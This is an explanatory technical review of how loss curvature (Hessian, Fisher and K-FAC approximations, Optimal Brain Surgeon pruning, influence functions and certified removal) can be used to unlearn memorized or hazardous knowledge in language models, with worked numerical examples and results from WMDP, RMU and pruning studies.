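# Using Loss Curvature to Find and Remove Hazardous Memorized Knowledge in Language Models

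## Loss curvature, memorization and unlearning: the basic ideas

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, which leaves information from that text in the weights. Much of this information is useful, such as grammar, programming languages and the capitals of countries, but some is unwanted, such as private email addresses, copyrighted passages or details that would help someone build a biological weapon. Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove unwanted content from a trained model without training a new one from scratch.

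Removing memorized knowledge from a model requires deciding which weights to change, and loss curvature is one guide. The loss measures how badly a model predicts its text. Its curvature shows how sensitive the model's performance is to moving the weights in a given direction. If memorized content had its own directions, and those directions had a recognizable curvature, a developer could remove those directions and leave the rest of the model alone. Researchers have used curvature since 1989 to decide which weights can be removed from a network. It is a newer and harder question whether curvature can identify dangerous knowledge precisely enough to be useful.

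### Why remove knowledge instead of training a model to refuse

The usual safeguard against misuse is to train a model to decline harmful requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around the refusal) can bring it out. Developers can also leave hazardous documents out of the training data, but they must decide this before an expensive training run, and anyone who can fine-tune the model (continue its training on new text) can put the information back. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued for unlearning in *The WMDP Benchmark* because a jailbreak gains an attacker little if the model lacks the information.

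The strength of the argument for unlearning depends on who holds the weights. A company that serves its model over the internet can unlearn hazardous material just before release, and again after a customer has fine-tuned the model. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can download them and train them further, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not address this threat. Unlearning also has a drawback that refusal does not, because much of the knowledge it removes is dual-use. This is especially true in cybersecurity, where defenders need to know what attackers know. Li and colleagues propose giving ordinary users the unlearned model and reserving the original for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, so the developer must check who its customers are.

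An unlearning method usually starts with two collections of text. The forget set is the data whose influence or output the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the data on which the model's behavior should stay the same. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) frames the task as a trade-off between making the model unlikely to produce the forget set's content and changing its output probabilities on the retain set as little as possible. The paper calls success on the forget set "output suppression". A method's specificity is how little it changes the model's behavior outside the forget set.

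Output suppression changes what a model produces without necessarily removing the information from its weights. Removal means the information is no longer in the weights, so no prompt, measurement or further training can recover it. A model trained to answer every question about viruses with gibberish may still contain the virology knowledge. The difference matters in practice because fine-tuning is a common and effective way to undo unlearning, as McKinney and colleagues note.

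In principle, a clear test of removal is to retrain the model on everything except the forget set and compare the result with the unlearned model. McKinney and colleagues use such a comparison on an artificial task, in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget them. For hazardous topics, developers mostly cannot run this test, because they rarely know which documents the model learned a subject from. Their forget set is a sample of writing on the topic and may not contain those documents.

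### Steep and flat directions

Let w stand for the list of all the model's weights, L(w) for the loss, and d for a small change to the weights. A standard result of calculus, the second-order Taylor expansion, gives the loss after the change:

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd

Here g is the gradient, a list with one slope per weight. H is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. Near the end of training the average loss has almost stopped falling, so g is close to zero and the last term decides what a small change costs. (Large models seldom reach an exact minimum, so this is an idealization, and the whole formula loses accuracy as d grows.)

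Consider a model with only two weights whose output depends almost entirely on their sum. Suppose the gradient is zero and the Hessian is

H = [5.05  4.95]
    [4.95  5.05]

Raising both weights by 0.1 changes their sum, and the formula gives an increase in loss of 0.1. If we instead raise one weight by 0.1 and lower the other by 0.1, the sum stays the same and the loss rises by only 0.001. The two changes cover the same distance in weight space, but the first raises the loss a hundred times as much.

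The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the eigenvectors of this matrix. Multiplying an eigenvector by H stretches or shrinks it without turning it, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which its length changes. The eigenvalues here, 10 for the steep direction and 0.1 for the flat one, equal the curvature of the loss along those directions. A Hessian has as many perpendicular eigenvectors as the model has weights, so sorting them by eigenvalue ranks a complete set of directions from steepest to flattest. Looking at the weights one at a time would not reveal these directions, because each weight has a curvature of 5.05 on its own and neither looks more expendable than the other.

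A low-curvature direction is one along which a change barely affects the loss averaged over a dataset. If a direction has a curvature of 1,000 on one passage in a million and zero on all the others, a small step along it would wreck the model's prediction of that passage, but its average curvature would be 0.001, which would put it near the bottom of a ranking over the whole dataset. Measured curvature also depends on which dataset is used, since a direction that is flat for encyclopedia articles may matter a great deal for code.

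### The Fisher matrix and K-FAC

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that makes 49 quintillion entries, far too many to compute or store. McKinney and colleagues discuss two common workarounds. The first is to multiply the Hessian by a single vector without forming the matrix, but in practice this is done on small batches of data, which leaves out the rest of the dataset. The second is to keep only the diagonal, one number per weight, and ignore all interactions between weights. In the two-weight example, both diagonal entries are 5.05, so they don't distinguish the steep direction from the flat one.

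Most methods in this field start by replacing the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, F. To compute it, these methods run the model on a piece of text, sample a next token from the model's own predicted probabilities, and take the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to the weights. They then multiply the gradient by its transpose and average the resulting matrices over many texts and samples. F measures how much a weight change alters the model's output probabilities. Changing the weights by d shifts those probabilities by roughly ½ dᵀFd on average, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

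The Fisher matrix, which tracks changes in a model's output, and the Hessian, which tracks changes in its loss, need not agree in general. They are close for language models because developers use cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The Gauss-Newton matrix connects the two. It is what remains of the Hessian if one treats the network's raw outputs as a linear function of its weights and keeps only the curvature that comes from the loss formula. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) shows why it equals the Fisher matrix here. The second derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the raw outputs depends only on the predicted probabilities, not on which token is correct, so it is the same whether one uses the real token or a random draw.

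This equality holds between the Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices. The Hessian can still differ from both and, unlike them, can have negative eigenvalues. Dangel and colleagues also warn against the empirical Fisher matrix, which takes less compute and is built from outer products of gradients computed on the actual next tokens. Despite its name, it differs from the Fisher matrix and can be a poor guide to curvature.

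The Fisher matrix is as large as the Hessian, so it too must be approximated. Most of the later work uses K-FAC, an approximation that Martens and Grosse (2015) introduced in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*. They designed it to speed up training and did not have forgetting in mind.

K-FAC exploits the structure of a network layer. A weight matrix W receives a list of activations a, the numbers coming from the layer before, and produces the outputs Wa. During training, the standard backpropagation algorithm computes a gradient δ for those outputs: how much the loss would change if each output moved. The gradient for W itself is then the product δaᵀ, so that each weight's gradient is one output gradient times one input activation. K-FAC, in the form that matters here, makes two simplifications. It ignores all interactions between different weight matrices,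 and within one matrix it treats activations and output gradients as statistically independent. The part of the Fisher matrix that belongs to W then splits into two small pieces:

F ≈ G ⊗ A, with A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of δδᵀ

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces every entry of G with that entry times the whole of A. (Some authors write A ⊗ G; the order depends only on how they list the weights.) A weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 14,000 outputs has 56 million weights, so its exact Fisher block has about 3 quadrillion entries, while A and G together have only 212 million.

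Martens and Grosse called the factorization "a major approximation" and did not expect it to be exact under any realistic assumptions. To support it, they compared K-FAC with the exact Fisher matrix in a small classifier of handwritten digits, with hidden layers of 20 units each, and found that K-FAC reproduced the coarse structure fairly well. That network is much smaller than a language model, and the better support for K-FAC at scale comes from how methods that use it perform.

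### A worked example with four directions

Each eigenvector of G ⊗ A pairs an eigenvector u of G with an eigenvector v of A, and the curvature along it is the product of their eigenvalues. The pair defines a rank-one component of the weight matrix, uvᵀ, which measures how much of the activation pattern v is in the input and adds a proportional amount of u to the output.

Suppose a weight matrix has two inputs and two outputs, and so four weights. Let A have eigenvalues 4 and 1, with eigenvectors v₁ and v₂, and let G have eigenvalues 2 and 0.5, with eigenvectors u₁ and u₂. The pattern v₁ is then stronger in the incoming activations than v₂, and the model's predictions are more sensitive to the output direction u₁ than to u₂.

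| Direction | Eigenvalue of G | Eigenvalue of A | Curvature | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ with v₁ | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64% |
| u₁ with v₂ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 16% |
| u₂ with v₁ | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 16% |
| u₂ with v₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4% |

The total curvature is 12.5. A step of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.04 along the steepest direction and by 0.0025 along the flattest. The two middle directions have equal curvature, so K-FAC ranks them the same, even though one joins a weak input to a sensitive output and the other joins a strong input to an insensitive output.

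The same numbers show how the independence assumption can fail. Suppose that half of all tokens have activations only along v₁ and output gradients only along u₁, with a squared activation of 8 and a squared gradient of 4. The other half have activations only along v₂ and gradients only along u₂, with squares of 2 and 1. The averages are unchanged, so A still has eigenvalues 4 and 1, G still has 2 and 0.5, and K-FAC still estimates curvatures of 8, 2, 2 and 0.5. The true curvatures are 16, 0, 0 and 1, because no token combines v₁ with u₂ or v₂ with u₁. K-FAC therefore ranks the direction that pairs v₂ with u₂ last, although it has the second-highest curvature. In this extreme case, deleting the direction that K-FAC ranks as flattest would remove one that affects the loss and keep two that don't.

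EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, repairs this part of the error. It keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors and makes a second pass over the data, in which it projects each gradient onto each eigenvector and takes the average squared projection as the new eigenvalue. In the example, it would recover 16, 0, 0 and 1 exactly. It still does not capture interactions between different weight matrices, and it has to store one more number per weight. McKinney and colleagues calculate that the memory EK-FAC needs grows in proportion to the size of the model, and report that researchers have applied versions of it to models with 52 billion weights.

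### Recitation, factual knowledge and capability

"Memorized" covers several things that a model can retain from its training text, and a method that works on one may do nothing to another. Recitation is reproducing a passage of training text word for word. Researchers test for it by giving a model the opening of a passage and checking whether it produces the rest. Factual knowledge is specific information that a model must have picked up but can state in wordings that never occurred in its training data. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses the example of Paris being the capital of France. A capability is the ability to work something out, such as following a chain of logic or finding the fault in a program. The paper treats these as regions of a continuum. Arithmetic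 illustrates the overlap, since a model might calculate 7 + 5 or simply remember the answer.

Hazardous knowledge is information that would help someone cause severe harm, and most of it is factual. Someone trying to make a pathogen more transmissible wants to know which techniques work and how to carry them out, and a paraphrase of a journal article would serve them as well as an exact quotation. The model may also have learned the same fact from dozens of documents that word it differently, so there is no single passage to delete. Evidence that a method stops recitation, as Goodfire's weight edit largely does, is therefore not enough to show that it can remove hazardous knowledge.

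Hazardous knowledge is harder to separate from general capability in some fields than in others. Harm in biology depends a good deal on specialized facts. In cybersecurity, much of the danger comes from skill at reading code and finding its weaknesses, which also makes a model useful to ordinary programmers. It would be hard to remove that skill without making the model less useful to them.

### WMDP, MMLU and RMU

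Researchers cannot publish a list of the most dangerous facts to test whether models know them. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, instead tests knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of the dangerous material. Li and colleagues assembled 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing earns 25%. Specialists drew up scenarios of how an attacker might use a language model, then wrote questions based on them. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question, and the team discarded any that specialists considered too sensitive.

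The team had set aside 122 biosecurity questions as too hazardous to release. It tested Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, on these questions before and after unlearning. Both times, the model's accuracy on them was close to its accuracy on the public questions. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for more hazardous ones, although the test covered only biology.

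According to Li and colleagues, a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. The inference from a low score is also open to challenge, since a model can fail multiple-choice questions on facts that other tests still detect.

The benchmark includes texts for unlearning as well as questions. The biosecurity forget set consists of biomedical papers from PubMed, which the team also used to generate questions. The cybersecurity forget set consists of passages from GitHub, filtered for relevance. Neither set contains the questions, so a method has to generalize from the texts to the topic. The team also built retain sets of harmless biology and computing texts, but found that unlearning worked better with Wikitext, a collection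 of Wikipedia articles, because text too close to the forget set tended to make the model relearn the subject. The team did not attempt unlearning for chemistry because they doubted that the gain in safety would outweigh the damage to general ability.

Researchers usually measure that damage with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects. An unlearned model should score near 25% on WMDP and as well as before on MMLU. The MMLU subjects most at risk are virology and computer security, along with college biology and computer science. They make up a small part of the test, so damage to them may barely change the overall score.

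Li and colleagues published an unlearning method with the benchmark, and it has become the standard of comparison for later methods. RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, does not use curvature. It fine-tunes the model on the sum of two penalties on the activations at one chosen layer. The first is the squared distance between the activations on text from the forget set and a fixed random vector of large size. The second is the squared distance between the activations on text from the retain set and their values in the original model. This turns the layer's output on hazardous text into something close to noise, which later layers cannot use to produce an answer, and leaves its output on other text much as before. Fine-tuning changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. McKinney and colleagues found that RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 64.3% to 30.4% on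 the biosecurity questions and from 44.7% to 27.1% on the cybersecurity questions, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.4% to 57.5%. Li and colleagues found the collateral damage in closely related subjects, introductory virology and computer security. They also trained simple classifiers to read the correct answers off the unlearned model's internal activations, and these did little better than chance. They concluded that RMU does more than hide the knowledge superficially, although this kind of test can rule out only what a simple classifier can find.

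## Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon: pruning by curvature

Pruning a network means permanently setting some of its weights to zero. Engineers do it to make networks smaller and faster. The simplest approach is to delete the smallest weights. In 1989 three researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed ranking the weights by second derivatives instead.

### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, defined the saliency of a weight as the rise in the loss when one deletes it. Measuring this directly would mean deleting each weight in turn and running the network on all its data again, so they predicted it from the Taylor expansion. Deleting weight k is a change d with −w_k in position k and zeros everywhere else. If training has reached a minimum, the gradient term vanishes, and what remains is

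s_k = ½ h_kk w_k²

where h_kk is the k-th diagonal entry of the Hessian. Both the size of a weight and its curvature matter. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 10 costs 0.05 to delete, while a weight of 2 with a curvature of only 0.1 costs 0.2. (Goodfire's weight edit, a much later method, ranks directions by curvature alone and leaves out the size of the weight.)

Deleting two weights, k and j, increases the loss by s_k + s_j + h_kj w_k w_j. Optimal Brain Damage (OBD) drops the last term, so it needs only the diagonal of the Hessian, which a procedure much like backpropagation computes with about as much computation as a gradient. OBD deletes a batch of low-saliency weights, retrains the network and repeats.

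Le Cun and colleagues tested OBD on a network that read handwritten zip code digits and had 2,578 adjustable parameters. Deleting the parameters with the lowest saliency raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest ones. The formula predicted the rise well until about 30% of the parameters were gone, after which the terms it ignored began to matter. With 60% of its parameters deleted and the rest retrained, the network performed almost as well as before on both training and test data.

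They also used saliencies to redesign an earlier network with 10,000 parameters, and found they could remove an entire layer. Removing it increased the squared error tenfold on the training data but by only 50% on the test data, and the network misclassified slightly fewer test digits than before. This suggests that much of what the network lost was probably its close fit to particular training examples.

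### Optimal Brain Surgeon

OBD leaves the surviving weights where they are until retraining. In the early 1990s Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, asked how the other weights should move to make up for a deletion. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon or OBS, looks for the change d that minimizes ½ dᵀHd on the condition that weight q becomes zero, which means d_q = −w_q. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the condition, the quantity to minimize is

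½ dᵀHd + λ(d_q + w_q)

Setting its derivative with respect to d to zero gives d = −λH⁻¹e_q, where e_q is a list with a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. The condition then fixes λ at w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq, so the best change and its cost are

d = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q  and  L_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

OBS uses the inverse Hessian both to score each weight and to calculate how to adjust the others when that weight is removed. If the Hessian is diagonal, [H⁻¹]_qq equals 1/h_qq and the estimated increase in loss is the same as in OBD.

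In the two-weight model from the previous section, the output depends almost entirely on the sum of the weights. Suppose both weights equal 1. Deleting one and leaving the other alone raises the loss by about 2.5. OBS deletes one and adjusts the other to 1.98, which nearly preserves the sum and increases the loss by only 0.1.

With only two weights, OBD and OBS always delete the same one, because the ratio between the two scores is the same under both methods. With three weights they can disagree. Take

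H = [5  4  0]
    [4  5  0]
    [0  0  4]

and weights of 1, 2 and 1.

| Weight | Value | Cost according to OBD | Cost according to OBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| w₂ | 2 | 10 | 3.6 |
| w₃ | 1 | 2 | 2 |

OBD deletes w₃, which raises the loss by 2. OBS deletes w₁ and increases w₂ from 2 to 2.8, which raises the loss by only 0.9. The effects of w₁ and w₂ partly overlap, so adjusting one can partly make up for deleting the other, but no other weight can make up for deleting w₃.

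Hassibi and Stork computed the inverse Hessian by adding one training example at a time. They left out the part of the Hessian that depends on the network's remaining errors, which reduces it to the Gauss-Newton matrix. They argued that this was an advantage, because a large network fits noise as well as signal and the omitted part would penalize losing that noise. The Gauss-Newton matrix often has no inverse, so they added a small constant to its diagonal.

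Their smallest test was a nine-weight network for XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In their illustrated case, deleting either the smallest weight or the one OBD selected left a network that could not learn XOR even with retraining. OBS deleted a different weight and kept the error at zero without retraining, and it selected a correct weight for every starting point they tried. On the three MONK's problems, benchmarks built from logical rules, OBS cut networks from 58 weights to 14, from 39 to 15 and from 39 to 4 with no loss of accuracy. They also pruned a version of NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce English text. Two rounds of pruning, with retraining in between, cut it from 5,546 weights to 1,560 and lowered its test error from 5,259 to 4,701.

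These networks are tiny, but every Hessian that Hassibi and Stork examined had large off-diagonal entries, so the diagonal alone is misleading. In a follow-up, *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Hassibi, Stork and Wolff (1993) found that the retraining OBD requires can make a network perform worse on new data. They interpreted this as retraining putting noise back into the network.

### From small networks to language models

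The inverse Hessian has as many entries as the Hessian, so most later work on OBS is about approximating it with less computation. Singh and Alistarh (2020), in *WoodFisher*, replaced the Hessian with the empirical Fisher matrix and inverted it in blocks. They tested this on an image classifier with 300,000 weights, without retraining. Once more than 30% of the weights were gone, using only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix did worse than deleting the smallest weights. WoodFisher did much better than either, and at 80% its accuracy was about 10 percentage points above that of pruning by size. It also beat a pruner based on K-FAC on a small digit classifier, so K-FAC's independence assumption hurts pruning in practice.

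Retraining removed most of this advantage. On ResNet-50, a classifier with 25.5 million weights, Singh and Alistarh deleted 80% of the weights gradually and retrained between steps. Accuracy fell from 77.01% to 76.76% with WoodFisher and to 76.59% with pruning by size.

Retraining is too expensive for most users of large language models, which made the OBS adjustment valuable again. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) prunes each weight matrix separately, minimizing the change in its outputs on sample text instead of the rise in the model's loss. If the columns of X are the input activations, the Hessian for this problem is proportional to XXᵀ, and so to K-FAC's matrix A. The output-gradient matrix G does not appear, so SparseGPT accounts for how strongly text activates each input to a layer but not for how much the model's predictions depend on each output.

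Using only 128 passages of ordinary web text, SparseGPT deleted half the weights of OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion weights, in about four hours on one GPU. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (the exponential of its average loss, so lower is better) fell from 8.35 to 8.21. Deleting the smallest weights instead raised it above 40,000. Small models had fewer redundant weights, and the perplexity of the 125-million-weight version rose from 27.66 to 36.85.

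SparseGPT was still a standard baseline in 2026. Su and Wang (2026), in *ROSE*, applied it to LLaMA-3-8B and found that perplexity rose from 6.14 to 15.23 with 60% of the weights removed and to 40.48 with 70% removed. *ROSE* instead prunes the parts of a matrix with the largest expected errors first, while many weights remain to compensate. With 80% removed, this lowered perplexity from 203 to 172, though both values are far too high for a useful model. *MOONSHOT* (2026) tests recomputing the Hessian after each block of layers, and *OBS-Diff* (2025) extends the method to diffusion models. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) applies the OBS formula to the singular values of a weight matrix, which are the strengths of the rank-one components that add up to it. Its purpose is still compression, but it can delete whole directions instead of single weights, which makes it closer to the curvature-based edits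 that researchers use against memorization.

### What pruning forgets

A pruned network may have lost something specific even if its average accuracy is nearly unchanged. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for such losses in image classifiers in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained 30 networks at each of several pruning levels, deleting the smallest weights during training, and compared them with 30 unpruned networks. They counted an image as affected if the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks' most common answer.

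On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy from 76.68% to 72.60%. In 637 classes, accuracy was significantly higher or lower than expected from the overall drop, and the average loss was much larger than the average gain. Pruning affected 10.27% of the test images. These images were already hard for unpruned networks, which classified only 39.81% of them correctly.

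Hooker and colleagues then had 85 people describe a sample of affected and unaffected images. Classifying the affected images more often required a fine distinction between similar classes (43.55%, against 8.9% for unaffected images), and their labels were more often wrong or inadequate (20.05% against 8.90%). The evidence about rarity comes mainly from CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where uncommon attributes were overrepresented among the affected images.

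Some of this disagreement has little to do with lost capacity. Storing the weights at half precision barely changes a network and left accuracy at 76.65%, yet it affected 2,019 ImageNet images by the same definition, compared with 5,136 after 90% pruning. Almost any disturbance can change the label a network gives a borderline image. High pruning levels still affect many more images, which fits what average curvature would predict, since deleting a weight that serves only rare examples should barely raise the average loss. However, Hooker and colleagues pruned weights by size, so their study does not test that explanation directly.

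The pattern only partly carries over to text. Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, repeated the test with two small language models, BERT and a BiLSTM, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. Pruning again harmed a subset of hard examples most, but these came from both common and rare classes. These texts were only slightly unusual, at most about 2% longer than average and with 6% more difficult words in the comparison the paper details. None of the eight pruning methods used second derivatives.

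A more relevant test for hazardous knowledge is whether pruning affects facts and abilities differently. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) used SparseGPT to prune four models with 13 to 33 billion weights each. They asked factual questions with and without a passage containing the answer. In one set, the passage gave a made-up answer that contradicted the real one, so a model had to use the passage instead of its memory. They then measured how many weights SparseGPT could delete before accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

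| Task | Source of the answer | Weights deleted within the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, question only | Model's weights | 30% |
| WebQuestions, question only | Model's weights | 40% |
| TriviaQA with a passage | Weights or passage | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions with a passage | Weights or passage | 60% |
| DissentQA, with a made-up answer | Passage | 70% |

The models therefore lost facts well before they lost the ability to use information in the prompt. Even with 60% of their weights removed, they could also still learn a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt. This is encouraging for removing knowledge while keeping skills, but it may have little to do with curvature. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared separately trained models of different sizes, which suggests that storing facts takes more weights than these skills do.

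Pruning also reduced recitation when Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning as a Defense*, deleted the smallest weights of Pythia-12B, an open model with public training data. Averaged over two pruning levels, 35% and 45%, the share of sampled training passages that the model completed word for word fell from 2.2% to 1.4%, while perplexity rose from 7.42 to 8.20. Pruning only the attention layers cut recitation further, to 0.8%, but raised perplexity to 10.79. These measurements are rough, since the paper lists two recitation rates for the same unpruned smaller Pythia model, about 1.5% and 0.5%, depending on which pruning level the rate is the baseline for.

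### Why pruning cannot target a subject

None of these methods uses a forget set. They minimize damage to the average loss, or to a layer's outputs, on general text, so they first remove whatever that text depends on least. Deleting a recipe for a toxin may do as little damage as deleting the birthplace of a minor poet. Removing other hazardous knowledge may do more damage, because a laboratory technique that appears in thousands of biology papers may share weights with much of the model's harmless biology knowledge. Pruning more weights until a particular fact disappears would damage much else, as the perplexity of LLaMA-3-8B at 60% sparsity shows.

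The OBS adjustment can also work against forgetting. It changes the remaining weights to keep the network's behavior as close as possible to what it was before pruning, which preserves any unwanted content that the network uses when processing the sample text. Jin and colleagues scored only whether the model produced the exact answer, so the facts lost in their experiments may still be in the weights.

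OBS can be adapted to target a forget set by replacing the constraint that a weight must become zero with the constraint that the loss on the forget set must rise by a fixed amount. If g_f is the gradient of that loss and H is the Hessian of the retain-set loss, the same derivation gives a weight change proportional to H⁻¹g_f. This change raises the forget-set loss by the required amount, to a first approximation, with the smallest increase in retain-set loss. Fisher-based forgetting instead chooses its target by comparing how much each weight matters to the forget set with how much it matters to other data.

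## Influence functions: estimating and undoing the effect of training data

The product H⁻¹g gives the most efficient way to raise the loss on a forget set. Statisticians used it earlier to estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point had been missing, and they call this estimate an influence function. Retraining without the data point would give the exact change, but doing this for every training example is impractical for a large network. Computing the influence function requires only the trained weights, the gradient of the loss on the data point and the inverse Hessian.

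### Deriving the removal update

Let L(z, w) be the loss on a single training example z, and let L(w) be the average of these losses over all n examples. If training has reached a minimum, the gradient ∇L(w) is zero. Removing z subtracts its share, (1/n)L(z, w), from the average, and the minimum moves to w + d. (Dividing by n instead of n − 1 makes no difference to where the minimum lies.) The gradient must be zero there too:

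∇L(w + d) − (1/n)∇L(z, w + d) = 0

For a small change d, the first term is close to ∇L(w) + Hd, and ∇L(w) is zero. In the second term, ∇L(z, w) can stand in for ∇L(z, w + d), because the difference is about as small as d and the factor 1/n shrinks it further. This leaves Hd ≈ (1/n)∇L(z, w), so

new weights ≈ old weights + (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The formula can be checked on a model with a single weight w, trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 with a loss of ½(w − x)² on each number x. The average loss is lowest at the mean, w = 4. Its curvature there is 1, and the slope of the loss on the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula predicts that removing 10 moves the weight to 4 + (1/5)(−6) = 2.8. The exact answer is 2.5, the mean of the other four numbers.

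The estimate falls short because H still includes the removed number's curvature. Without that curvature, H is 4/5 instead of 1, the step grows from −1.2 to −1.5, and the result is exactly 2.5. With a million numbers instead of five, the estimate after removing one would fall short by a millionth of the step.

The inverse Hessian divides each component of the gradient by the curvature in that direction. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a gradient with equal components in both moves the weights 100 times as far in the flatter direction. Moving the weights in that direction barely changes the loss on the other training examples, so those examples do little to limit the movement. An unusual example whose gradient lies in flat directions therefore has a large effect on the weights.

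### Influence functions in neural networks

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the idea to neural networks. They wanted to trace a prediction back to the training examples behind it, so they multiplied the weight change by the gradient of the loss on a test example:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

If the result is positive, removing z would make the prediction worse. To rank a training set, one computes H⁻¹∇L(z_test) once and takes its dot product with the gradient of every training example. Koh and Liang computed this term without forming H by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as long as computing a gradient.

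They first tested the formula on logistic regression, a linear classifier whose loss has a single minimum, using 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They retrained the model without each of the 500 most influential images in turn, and the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. They then tried a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters. Its training had not reached a minimum and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added a constant to the Hessian's diagonal, a step called damping. The predicted and actual changes still had a correlation of 0.86.

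In another experiment, Koh and Liang trained a model on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They first removed most of the children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, each of the four children in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. A behavior is easiest to remove when, as here, a few examples cause it. Koh and Liang left open how to estimate the effect of larger changes, such as removing a whole group of patients, because the derivation assumes that the weights barely change.

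### Certified removal

Someone who asks a company to delete their data may want proof that its model no longer reflects that data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) defines a standard for such proof. Training involves randomness, so the same data can produce different models, some more likely than others. Removal of an example is ε-certified if, for every set of possible models, the probability of ending up with a model in that set is within a factor of e^ε of what it would have been had the example never been used. When ε is 0.1, this factor is about 1.1, so even someone who inspects the weights could hardly tell whether the model was ever trained on the example. Certified removal is much stronger than output suppression.

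The guarantee holds for linear models with a convex, differentiable loss and a penalty on large weights, which together ensure a single minimum. Guo and colleagues take the step derived above but compute the Hessian on the remaining data. If the loss is a squared error, the step gives exactly the weights that retraining would produce, as it did for the mean of five numbers. In logistic regression, the curvature changes as the weights change, so a small error remains.

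Even a small error in removing an example can reveal that it was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which one weight is nonzero only if the model was trained on a particular example, so shrinking that weight almost to zero doesn't hide the example. To mask such errors, they add a linear term bᵀw to the training loss, where b is a list of random numbers. This shifts the minimum by a random amount large enough to hide the error. The term must be in the loss from the start of training, so a developer cannot certify removals from a logistic regression model trained without it.

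Each removal uses up part of the protection that the noise provides, and the developer must retrain once that protection runs out. The worst-case error for removing a batch of examples grows with the square of the number removed. In a test on a million photographs of scenes, a classifier that allowed more than 10,000 removals before retraining was 83.3% accurate, compared with 88.6% for one that allowed none. A removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training.

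That classifier was a linear layer on top of a deep network. Guo and colleagues assumed that the deep network had learned only from public images, which nobody would ask to remove, and their guarantee covered only the linear layer. The proof does not extend to the deep network, because its loss is non-convex and has many minima. Without the removed example, training might have ended up at a different minimum, and the curvature at the current weights is not enough to calculate how far away that minimum is.

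If the deep part has learned from private data, it must be trained with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the effect of any single example. On photographs of house numbers with ε near 0.1, a network trained entirely this way reached only 22.7% accuracy, while using differential privacy only for the deep part and certified removal for the last layer gave 71.2%. Researchers have since sought guarantees for deep networks, including in a 2024 paper cited in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025). McKinney and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for their language-model method.

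### Are the estimates accurate in deep networks?

Koh and Liang had tested only a tiny network, so *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining for larger ones. Basu, Pope and Feizi began with a small classifier of iris flowers, for which they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) during training and 0.51 without it. Increasing the network's width from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

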